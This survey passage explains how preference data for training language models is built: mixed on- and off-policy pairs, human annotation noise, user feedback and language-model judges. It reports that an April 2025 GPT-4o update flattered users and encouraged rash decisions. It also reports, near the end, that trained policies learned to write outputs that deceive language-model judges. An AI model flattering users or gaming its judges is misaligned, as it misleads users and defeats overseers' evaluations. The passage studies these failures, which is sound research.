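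AIR also tested how to combine the sources within pairs. For each prompt, He and colleagues drew four pairs from the eight responses, keeping the spread of margins the same in every condition. The best arrangement paired one on-policy response with each of the four off-policy ones. On average, it beat pairs from other models alone by 1.38 points and pairs from the starting model alone by 2.56.

He and colleagues attribute the gain from mixing to the direct contrast between the policy's responses and those of other models. Variety could also explain part of the gain over purely on-policy pairs, since the mixed pairs included responses from other models. AIR and the study by Li and Khashabi both used the SFT version of Tülu 3. Each found a different source better on its own, by about a point, but both found that mixing the sources was better than using either alone.

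A much smaller share of on-policy data may be enough. Pan and colleagues had the same starting model generate rejected responses and mixed these into off-policy data at shares of 10% and 20%. With high-quality chosen responses, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 80.8 to 82.2. With low-quality chosen responses, the gains were smaller, from 25.8 to 27.7 and from 79.3 to 80.0. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

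They conclude that on-policy data amplifies the benefit of good chosen responses but cannot make up for poor ones. The AlpacaEval results support this, but the improvement was not general. In the high-quality condition, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, fell by about two points.

### When the source reveals the winner

Mixing response sources can fail badly if one source always wins, as in the AIR runs described earlier. The table adds results from the separate benchmarks and from a run in which the on-policy response always won.

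| Pairs | ArenaHard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.87 |
| Either source can win | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.39 |
| On-policy always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.37 |
| Off-policy always chosen | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.88 |

He and colleagues call the last result a catastrophic collapse. Compared with the starting model, the main loss was five points on LiveBench. On the other two benchmarks, the model mostly failed to improve.

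They suggest that the policy learned a shortcut. If the source always predicts the winner, any habit that identifies the source will look like a mark of quality. Suppose the starting model opens 60% of its responses with "Certainly" and the other models open 10% of theirs that way. If each source wins half the time, the word opens 35% of both the chosen and the rejected responses, so DPO neither rewards nor penalises it. If the off-policy response always wins, the word opens 10% of the chosen responses and 60% of the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues' result on what DPO converges to then gives the word a reward of the logarithm of one sixth, or −1.8, although it has nothing to do with the quality of the answer.

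The shortcut is probably less harmful when the on-policy response always wins than when it always loses. In the first case training rewards the policy for writing as it already does, while in the second it pushes the policy away from its own style without limiting how it writes instead.

Another experiment by Pan and colleagues shows that the collapse can be avoided. They used the same starting model and again took every chosen response from elsewhere and every rejected one from the policy, but this time the policy wrote new rejected responses as training progressed. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.7 to 37.6. Training the starting model only to imitate the chosen responses raised the score to 35.8, and Pan and colleagues prove that when $\beta$ is small, this form of DPO does nearly the same thing as imitation.

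The fresh responses may explain the difference. In AIR, the rejected responses were fixed samples from the starting model, so training could keep penalising that model's patterns after the policy had stopped producing them. If the policy keeps generating new rejected responses, these become more like the chosen ones as the policy improves, and it becomes harder to tell which source a response came from. Neither team tested this explanation, and their experiments also differed in the chosen responses and most of the benchmarks. The question matters in practice because *3D-Properties* describes off-policy chosen and on-policy rejected responses as a common arrangement in industry, and methods that use a fixed pair of generating models create the same link between a response's source and its label.

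### Giving likelier responses more weight

A developer with an off-policy dataset can also keep every pair but give some more weight. DPO treats pairs the policy might generate the same as pairs it would almost never generate. To address this, *WPO* (2024) introduces weighted preference optimization, which multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight that depends on how probable the responses are under the current policy.

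Raw probabilities would be useless as weights because they are tiny and shrink with length, so WPO adjusts for length. For example, if two 40-token responses have log-probabilities of −20 and −80, their averages per token are −0.5 and −2, which give weights of $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$ and $e^{-2} = 0.14$. If a pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights, a pair with two responses like the first gets 0.37 and a pair with two like the second gets 0.018. The first pair therefore counts 20 times as much. Without the length adjustment, it would count about $10^{52}$ times as much, and the second pair would have almost no effect on training.

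*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that WPO's weighting, which uses only a response's probability under the current policy, is not a proper statistical correction. For the data to stand in for the policy's own responses, each weight should be that probability divided by the response's probability under the model that wrote it. For example, if the policy gives two responses a probability of 0.02 each, while their source gave them 0.01 and 0.04, the dataset contains too few responses like the first and too many like the second. The correct weights are 2 and 0.5, but weighting by the policy's probability alone would treat the two equally. Still, WPO consistently improved on DPO in the paper's experiments.

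Song lists several methods related to WPO, including TIS-DPO, which weights individual tokens instead of whole pairs. All of them reduce the mismatch between the policy and the data, but none can add a response that the dataset lacks. They may also work poorly for weak policies. If Zephyr gained from UltraFeedback because the responses were unlike its own, a method that gives unlikely responses less weight would reduce the influence of the most useful ones.

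### Getting varied candidates

Sampling the same model repeatedly often produces near-duplicates. If a policy gives 80% of its probability to one way of answering, four samples will all take that approach 41% of the time. Earlier preference training may have caused some of this narrowing. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), human judges systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias, so training on their judgements makes the model more predictable. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) is named after a lighthouse keeper who recurs in stories written by language models.

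The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, $\tau$. The probability of each possible next token is raised to the power $1/\tau$, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 59%, 26% and 15%. The rarest token is now three times as likely, which is a problem if that token is an error.

Li and Khashabi sampled four responses per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 24.4 on AlpacaEval 2 before preference training. They used a reward model to pick the best and worst. They also tried asking Llama for a different answer each time.

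| Source of the candidates | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO | Average reward of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 26.9 | −9.4 |
| Temperature 2 | 26.8 | −10.6 |
| Temperature 3 | 26.2 | −10.8 |
| Asking for a different answer | 21.4 | −10.8 |
| Equal mix of on- and off-policy | 29.4 | −3.4 |

They conclude that extra diversity does harm when it comes from poor responses. Raising the temperature did slight harm. Asking for different answers left the model worse than it was before training. Those candidates were about as good on average as the ones at temperature 3, so average quality can't be the whole explanation. Another reason may be that an answer written to differ from an earlier one makes less sense on its own.

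The mixture's success doesn't show that diversity is why using several models helps, because its candidates were also much better. A large pool may also be less varied than it looks. *PRISM* (2026) cites evidence that different models give similar responses to open-ended prompts.

In verbalized sampling, the developer prompts the model for several responses at once, such as five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one from the list according to those probabilities. The earlier jokes are in the model's context as it writes the later ones, which should make repetition less likely. The model writes the probabilities as text, and they may not match how often it would produce each joke if asked for just one. A joke late in the list may be very unlikely as a response to the plain request, so it could be on-policy in the sense that the model wrote it, but off-policy by Zhang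 and colleagues' definition. Li and Khashabi's poor result with a similar technique is a reason to check such candidates before training on them.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the same sampling but changes which candidates enter the pair. Its method, DivPO, sets a threshold for the reward. The chosen response is the most unusual one above the threshold, and the rejected response is the least unusual one below it. Suppose a judge marks seven stories. Three about lighthouse keepers get 9, 8 and 8, and one about a tram driver gets 8. Below the threshold, two more lighthouse stories get 5 and 4, and a story about a ship's cook gets 4. Choosing the highest-scoring story would reward another lighthouse story. DivPO instead chooses the tram driver story, which scores one point lower, and rejects one of the weak lighthouse stories. The same rule would be riskier for the bread question,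 where an answer with a decent mark may be unusual only because it leaves out the explanation.

DivPO needs at least one good, unusual candidate to choose. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) suggests that such candidates exist but can take many samples to find. In about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models, the output was often repetitive for common forms and subjects, but sampling on that scale also produced novel poems. If a novel kind of poem appears once in 1,000 samples, a developer who takes four samples has a 0.4% chance of seeing it, and would need almost 700 for a 50% chance. Changing the prompt may require fewer samples, since the models came close to human diversity on especially rare or unusual prompts.

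## Human judgements and user feedback

In a typical annotation task, a person reads a prompt and two responses, then says which is better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, offered five options: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better and B much better. Its 87 participants judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. They worked for about half an hour at $14 an hour and could add notes to explain their choices. After the researchers removed incomplete pairs and the work of people who had failed attention checks, 821 judgements remained. Of these, 18% were ties, which only some training losses can use.

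Written guidelines tell annotators what to value. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators were told to judge the substance of a response and had to justify their choices in writing. A language model then sorted the justifications by topic. Only 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned factors linked to sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The researchers take this as a sign that the guidance worked. But annotators who know they should ignore style may leave it out of their explanations even when it sways them.

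### How annotators read

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded which words annotators looked at. They blurred the text on the screen, so that participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The 300 participants each judged ten pairs, and three people judged every pair. Each participant earned $3 for a tutorial and the ten pairs, or about 30 cents a judgement. A prompt and its two responses averaged 356 words. The resulting dataset is called PreferRead.

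Participants reread text in 54% of trials, most often in the response they then chose. They skipped more of the responses they rejected, and mostly skipped words near the end. A reader who stops early may miss the explanation buried in response B of the bread example, or a false claim in a last paragraph.

Skimming didn't reduce agreement. Annotators who agreed with each other had read 58% of the words on average, and those who disagreed had read 57%. But two annotators can agree and still both miss a mistake in text they skipped. Annotators disagreed more when they switched back and forth between the two responses, probably because people do this when a choice is hard. Some people in a pilot study complained that the blurring slowed them down, so annotators may read somewhat differently without it.

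### Noise, disagreement and bias

Noise means that the same person would answer the same question differently on another occasion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a 2024 dataset unrelated to a 2026 paper also called PRISM. One annotator rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, the user wrote "Hello", and the chatbot returned the greeting and offered to help.

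Annotators can disagree even if each would give the same answer next week. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Clearer instructions might resolve this case, but not a difference in values.

Bias is an error that people share. If most annotators believe that mould makes bread go stale, they will prefer response D even though it is wrong.

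Collecting more labels averages out noise. It doesn't remove disagreement, but it gives the developer a better estimate of how opinion is split. It doesn't remove bias either, and it makes the wrong answer look more certain. A developer can detect noise by repeating questions and disagreement by comparing annotators, but detecting bias requires an outside check, such as review by a subject expert.

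Noise and bias can also occur together. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the pooled judgements too permissive.

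The rating scale may explain part of this result. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict annotators tend to look reliable. A changed verdict also doesn't show that the new one is better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

### How often annotators agree

Two people who choose between two responses at random will agree half the time, so a raw agreement rate can look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

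$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 70% of pairs and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.4. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements on a scale more heavily than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of annotators.

Published levels of agreement vary widely. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports low agreement for two datasets of human preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer2* (2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) report much higher agreement for the datasets they introduce.

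| Judgements | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| PreferRead, three annotators per pair | de Langis and colleagues | alpha 0.25 |
| MultiPref, four annotators per pair | *Diverging Preferences* | weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences, three to five annotators per pair | *Diverging Preferences* | weighted kappa 0.39 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness marks, before filtering | *HelpSteer2* | weighted kappa 0.47 |
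| HelpSteer2 helpfulness marks, after filtering | *HelpSteer2* | weighted kappa 0.71 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | *HelpSteer3-Preference* | weighted kappa 0.89 |

Agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.71 because the researchers removed annotators they did not trust and kept only the three most similar marks out of up to five. Keeping the most similar marks raises agreement even when the judgements are random. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three will always make the same choice, so keeping the three most similar votes produces perfect agreement.

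HelpSteer3-Preference used specialists for its science, coding and multilingual samples, which make up 54% of the dataset. Their expertise may have helped, but its 0.89 isn't directly comparable with PreferRead's 0.25 because the annotators and tasks were so different. PreferRead reused pairs from an Anthropic dataset, and its annotators chose the same response as the original annotator 59% of the time. Anthropic's researchers had reported 63% agreement with their own annotators.

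People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the gap between the two rates could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless kept only the "much better" judgements for training and testing their reward model, which left 291 pairs.

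### What random errors do to a reward

Suppose 90% of people truly prefer response A to response B, but a random 20% of the labels come out the wrong way round. If $p$ is the true share and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, the share of labels that favour A is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds. The true difference is $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.20, but the difference inferred from the labels is $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, or 1.05. The reward model will still rank A above B, as it would for any error rate below 50%, but it will underestimate the gap by about half. Even if everyone preferred A, only 80% of the labels would favour it, so the inferred difference could never exceed 1.39.

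Random errors shrink large differences more than small ones, so clear wins start to look more like narrow ones. If 60% of people prefer A, the true difference is 0.41 and the inferred one is 0.24, a fall of 41%, compared with 52% for the larger difference. Errors that all favour the same response are more dangerous because they can reverse the order. If a fifth of the people who should choose A choose B, and nobody makes the opposite mistake, a 60% preference for A becomes 48%.

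An error rate of 20% is realistic. If a person has a fixed preference but chooses wrongly 20% of the time, two answers to the same question will both be right 64% of the time and both be wrong 4% of the time, so they will match 68% of the time. This is the same rate as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The two figures are identical partly by luck, and some of the participants in that study may have changed their minds or moved to "about the same".

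A developer who knows the error rate can reverse the calculation: $(0.74-0.2)/(1-0.4) = 0.9$. Christiano and colleagues make a correction of this kind by assuming that raters sometimes answer at random.

### How many judgements a comparison needs

Developers also ask people to compare two models, for example after training them on different preference datasets. This takes many more judgements than labelling one pair. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives an estimate based on the margin $\delta$, the difference between a model's win rate and 50%:

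$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

This number of judgements gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding one when the models are equal. For a win rate of 56%, $\delta$ is 0.06 and $n$ is about 731. Halving $\delta$ would quadruple $n$. Because $n$ includes only judgements that pick a winner, the developer needs about 890 in total if 18% are ties.

Label errors increase the number of judgements a developer needs to detect which model people prefer. If people truly prefer one model 60% of the time, 263 accurate judgements are enough. With a 20% error rate, the observed win rate falls to 56%, and the developer needs 731 judgements.

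Lee also examined Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgements each, six had win rates within 10 percentage points of 50%. The typical pair in this group would need about 500 judgements to detect a difference, so a test that finds none may be too small.

Lee recommends starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the margin. But with 50 judgements, the standard error of the win rate is 7 points, which is more than the 6-point margin in Lee's example. A pilot of that size can identify a large difference but can't reliably tell a small one from none. Detecting a true win rate of 63% would require only 156 judgements, while detecting one of 51% would require about 26,000. The number of human judgements needed is one reason developers often use language models as judges, sometimes sending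 only selected cases to people.

### Whose preferences count

Annotators are rarely representative of the people who will use a model. PreferRead's participants, for example, were all native English speakers, and 80% were white. Some datasets aim to include a wider range of people and record who they are. PRISM has participants from 75 countries, but more than 40% came from the United States or the United Kingdom. Community Alignment has about 3,500 annotators from five countries.

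Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (*PLURAL*, 2026) object that both datasets mostly capture preferences between ordinary chatbot responses, without isolating the values behind them. Their own dataset starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which contains answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do, such as how to weigh family against leisure, and removed questions about personal habits or the state of the world. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

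A language model received each respondent's profile and answers to one group of questions. It wrote a prompt describing a realistic dilemma, along with one response that fitted the answers and one that did not. If a respondent valued independence in children over obedience, the prompt might come from a parent whose daughter wants to leave school for an apprenticeship, and the chosen response might support the daughter. A model then expanded the short responses into typical chatbot answers. The dataset contains about 500,000 such pairs.

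A language model inferred the preferences, and no survey respondent judged any of these responses. Someone who values obedience might still prefer the gentler advice. Survey answers can also be unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues cite 1964 research in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost random answers.

Agarwal and colleagues used the survey data and DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries, then compared each version's responses with the country's profile in GLOBE, an independent study of cultures. Training reduced the average distance from the profile by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). In a controlled comparison for India, training on PLURAL reduced the distance by 18%, compared with 7% for the same number of pairs based on invented personas.

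People in India, Brazil and Japan then compared responses from the trained and original models without knowing which was which. They judged the trained model's response more typical of their country's values about 66% of the time, although Brazil's 58% could be due to chance. The question was about typicality, so the test doesn't show which response people would rather receive.

The models for different countries also remained very similar, showing only about 18% of the variation found between the countries' profiles. An accurate account of a population's views can include some that a developer would not want a chatbot to promote. If a respondent thought that bribery was justifiable or that men had more right to a job than women, PLURAL's chosen responses take the same position.

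### What a majority label loses

Many developers reduce several judgements of a pair to one majority label. A vote of three to two then looks the same as a vote of five to zero. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a long one. If the developer keeps every label, the difference in reward is 0.41. If five people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority label, the short answer wins 68% of the time and the difference rises to 0.77. With a very large panel, the short answer would almost always win.

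Training can exaggerate a narrow majority even when the developer keeps every label. If the reference model writes the two answers equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution to the standard objective turns a reward difference of 0.41 into odds of 58 to 1. The trained model then gives the short answer 98% of the time, although 40% of people prefer the long one.

Ghafouri and colleagues also set out the case for pooling. Random inconsistencies average out over many labels, existing methods already produce useful models, and repeating questions to check for consistency costs money. Developers who want more detail can add parameters for individual annotators to the Bradley–Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that averaging can't remove errors that mostly go in one direction, and that people without an opinion need different treatment from people with a minority opinion, because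 only the minority opinion carries information about values.

The defence is convincing when one response is clearly better, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is true of many comparisons. It is weaker for contested questions, where the result depends on who the annotators are. Still, a chatbot needs some default behaviour, so its developer has to combine people's preferences somehow. Storing each annotator's label separately costs little and lets the developer change how the labels are combined later.

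### Learning from users' replies

Users often tell a chatbot what they think of its answers. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for these reactions in about 149,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. GPT-4 checked each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts for satisfaction (kappa 0.69) and less well for dissatisfaction (0.50).

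Suppose a user asks for a summary, receives 600 words and replies that this is far too long. The conversation before the summary becomes the prompt, and the summary becomes the rejected response. GPT-4 describes the user's preference, then writes a new summary that follows it, which becomes the chosen response. The method produced 20,281 pairs. In another version of the dataset, the model under training wrote both responses and saw the user's preference only when writing the chosen one.

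The user's complaint is evidence against the rejected response, but the user never saw the chosen one. Shi and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 to compare the two, using the user's preference as a checklist. The chosen response won more than 70% of the time when GPT-4 had written it, but only about half the time when a smaller model had. They discarded the smaller models' responses that failed this comparison.

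They then trained three models on these pairs and on pairs built from UltraFeedback's prompts. The scores are for AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before training | WildFeedback, on-policy | UltraFeedback, on-policy | WildFeedback, GPT-4 | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 29.0 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 30.1 | 28.8 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 42.6 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 40.6 |

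WildFeedback did better in five of the six comparisons. The users' reactions may not fully explain this, because WildFeedback's prompts were also real conversations of roughly 1,000 tokens, while UltraFeedback's prompts averaged 159.

Only about 13% of the conversations contained a clear reaction, and users who stay silent have no influence on the data. Dissatisfaction appeared in 2.5 times as many conversations as satisfaction. A user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain, so the method is likely to catch excessive length more often than factual errors. Some users also want harmful things, such as unfiltered answers. Shi and colleagues told the models to keep the chosen responses safe, but acknowledge that this isn't foolproof.

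### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

ChatGPT also lets users rate a single response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without comparing it to an alternative. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that used these ratings as an additional reward in reinforcement learning. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

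OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update combined several changes, including the new reward, fresher data and changes to the model's memory of users. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse.

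OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a small change could matter. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward, the frank answer gets the higher reward, 7.2 to 6.6, but at 40% the flattering answer does, 7.2 to 6.4.

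OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither account includes results from training the model without the user ratings, so how much the ratings contributed to the problem remains uncertain.

The checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, and measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences suggested they liked it. If users tend to reward agreement, that tendency affects both the training and the test, and testing more users would only have made their approval look more certain.

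Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well to it. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

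## Language models as judges

The simplest automatic judge is an ordinary chat model. The developer prompts it with a question and one response and asks for a score, for example from 0 to 9. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two responses, and the model scores both or picks the better one. Both methods are called "LLM-as-a-judge".

A reward model outputs only a number, with no fixed minimum or maximum. Some developers instead use a generative reward model, which is a language model trained specifically to judge. It writes out its reasons before giving a verdict.

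A prompted judge's mark can be read in more than one way, because the model assigns a probability to each possible digit before it writes one. If 7 has a probability of 50%, 8 has 40% and 9 has 10%, greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, gives a mark of 7, while the probability-weighted average is 7.6.

Pairwise judging requires more calls to the judge than marking responses one at a time. Marking eight responses takes eight calls, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. For this reason, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) mainly marked responses individually in the reinforcement learning experiments in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

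### Labels from written principles

*Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but took every harmlessness label from a language model. The researchers gave this "feedback model" the comparisons they would otherwise have given to crowdworkers, written as multiple-choice questions and preceded by a few worked examples. They trained a reward model on both the human and machine labels, and the rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

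The researchers called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. According to Song, the later work known as RLAIF (2023–2024) used off-the-shelf language models instead of annotators to compare responses.

Anthropic still uses a written document in this way, although its methods have changed a good deal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to make training data, including rankings of possible responses, and that this data can train later versions of Claude.

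### How AIR's judges did best

He et al. tested six ways of prompting Llama 3.1 70B to mark responses. Each run used the same prompts and number of pairs for DPO. In the pairwise versions, the judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its marks. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| What the judge did | Average after DPO |
|---|---|
| (No preference training) | 34.03 |
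| Marked one response, with a plain prompt | 43.45 |
| Marked two, with a plain prompt | 41.47 |
| Marked two, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Marked two, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| Marked two, with guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Marked two, with fine-grained guidelines and an explanation | 40.33 |

They suggest that showing the judge two responses at once overloads it, and that a detailed checklist leads it to consider too few aspects of quality. Language models wrote the fine-grained guidelines for each task, so the poor result may be due to the quality of those guidelines. The experiment tested guidelines and explanations only with two responses, so it doesn't show whether they would help or harm a judge that scores one at a time. Nearly half the gap between the two plain prompts comes from one benchmark, MT-Bench.

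In another test, marking each response once with greedy decoding beat averaging five randomly sampled marks by 1.9 points and using the probability-weighted average by 1.4. He et al. suggest that greedy decoding avoids the noise of random sampling, but averaging five marks should also reduce that noise.

Ties may offer a better explanation. In the bread example, B and C both get 7, so they can't form a preference pair. If five samples average 7.2 for B and 7.0 for C, they can form one. Finer marks may therefore add close pairs that are mostly noise.

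Finer scores are more useful in GRPO because it learns from differences between scores, so Liu and colleagues used probability-weighted scores as rewards.

### Marks, verdicts and critiques

As with reward models, a less accurate prompted judge can still produce better training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions. The judge checked each response against a list of criteria, either marking each one true or false or scoring it from 0 to 10. Two policies, two judges and four tests gave 16 comparisons. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the final answers.

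Marks from 0 to 10 gave better results than true-or-false answers in 10 of the 16 comparisons. With gpt-oss-20b, the stronger of the two judges, marks were better in seven of eight, by an average of about one point on a 100-point scale. Yet this judge agreed less often with the majority verdict of three stronger models when it gave marks than when it answered true or false.

The likely reason is that marks produce fewer ties. With five equally important criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only six different rewards, while marks from 0 to 10 allow 51.

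Zhang and colleagues also varied the point at which the judge wrote a critique. Having the judge give its verdict before its critique produced the best or joint best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B. They suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it.

This explains why the verdict should come before the critique, but not why verdict-first judges also beat judges that wrote no critique. A language model generates text in order, so a critique can't affect a verdict that comes before it. The difference must come either from chance or from the wording of the prompt, perhaps because asking for a critique makes the model more likely to give a verdict it can justify.

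### Choosing a judge by its benchmark score

RewardBench, a widely used test from 2024, measures how often a judge picks the better of two responses when the better one is already known. A study by He and colleagues compared Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model that scored 94.3 on this test, with Llama 3.1 70B, a prompted judge that scored 84.0. But the models trained on Llama's judgements did better on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average.

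The result is a good reason to run further tests before picking a judge from the top of a leaderboard, but one comparison can't show that the benchmark is useless. The two judges differ in size, training and model family as well as in how they give scores. Some of the final benchmarks also use a GPT-4 model as judge, and its judgements may be closer to those of another prompted chat model.

High scores on the old test may also have become easier to get. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most categories the judge has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The Skywork reward model from AIR scored 75.3 on the new test. Some models from other teams did well on the old test but not on the new one, which Malik and colleagues see as a possible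 sign that developers had tuned their models to the old test.

The new benchmark scores also predict how well a judge performs in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several responses and the judge picks one. In a test of 113 reward models, each chose from 16 responses that Tülu 3's SFT version had written to each question. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. This is encouraging for developers who build preference pairs, since the chosen response is often the one the judge scores highest in a similar set. It is weaker evidence about the rejected response, which is often the one the judge scores lowest.

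The benchmark was much less useful for predicting PPO results. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model with 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but decent ones, with scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all led to similar policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different starting model than the policy. A reward model trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse. The researchers advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own starting model.

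This may also explain part of AIR's result, since the policy and the prompted judge both came from Llama 3.1, while the reward model came from Gemma 2. However, the policy and judge were less closely matched than Malik and colleagues recommend, and their finding concerns PPO rather than DPO.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Suppose a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One response offers sympathy and practical advice, and the other gives a cold explanation of anxiety. A judge might prefer the first because it has bullet points. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how a benchmark can count a verdict as correct even when the judge's reason for it is bad. A policy trained on many such verdicts may learn to write bullet points instead of sympathetic answers.

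Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. When Qwen3-8B was trained with each judge, the reward rose steadily, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and got much worse with RRM-32B. On one of the three benchmarks, HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

Lai and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter score, which counts a verdict only if the reasons are also sound. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B falls from 74.7 on ordinary accuracy to 30.6 on the stricter score, and Qwen3-14B falls from 74.1 to 44.5. Across the judges they used for training, the stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the average performance of the policies trained with them, depending on the benchmark, while ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

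The contrast is probably overstated. It rests on only about seven judges, several of which the team trained itself. Their ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged from about 73% to 76%, which is too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and assessed whether each judge's reasons matched them, so the score may partly measure how closely a judge's reasoning resembles Gemini's.

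The same team used this idea to train judges. Rewarding a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but increased the share of unsound reasons from 40% to 47%. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the reasons were right raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut the share of unsound reasons to 29%. The policy averaged 53.9 before training, 59.4 after training with the first judge and 61.7 after training with the second.

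Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between tests and training. They treated gpt-oss-120b's marks as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce them. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a mark and others gave it immediately, but both kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well.

In reinforcement learning, policies trained with the non-reasoning judges received increasingly high scores from their own judge but increasingly low scores from gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored highly with both, but they did so by learning to write outputs that deceive language model judges. Their high scores from gpt-oss-120b therefore don't show that their answers were better.

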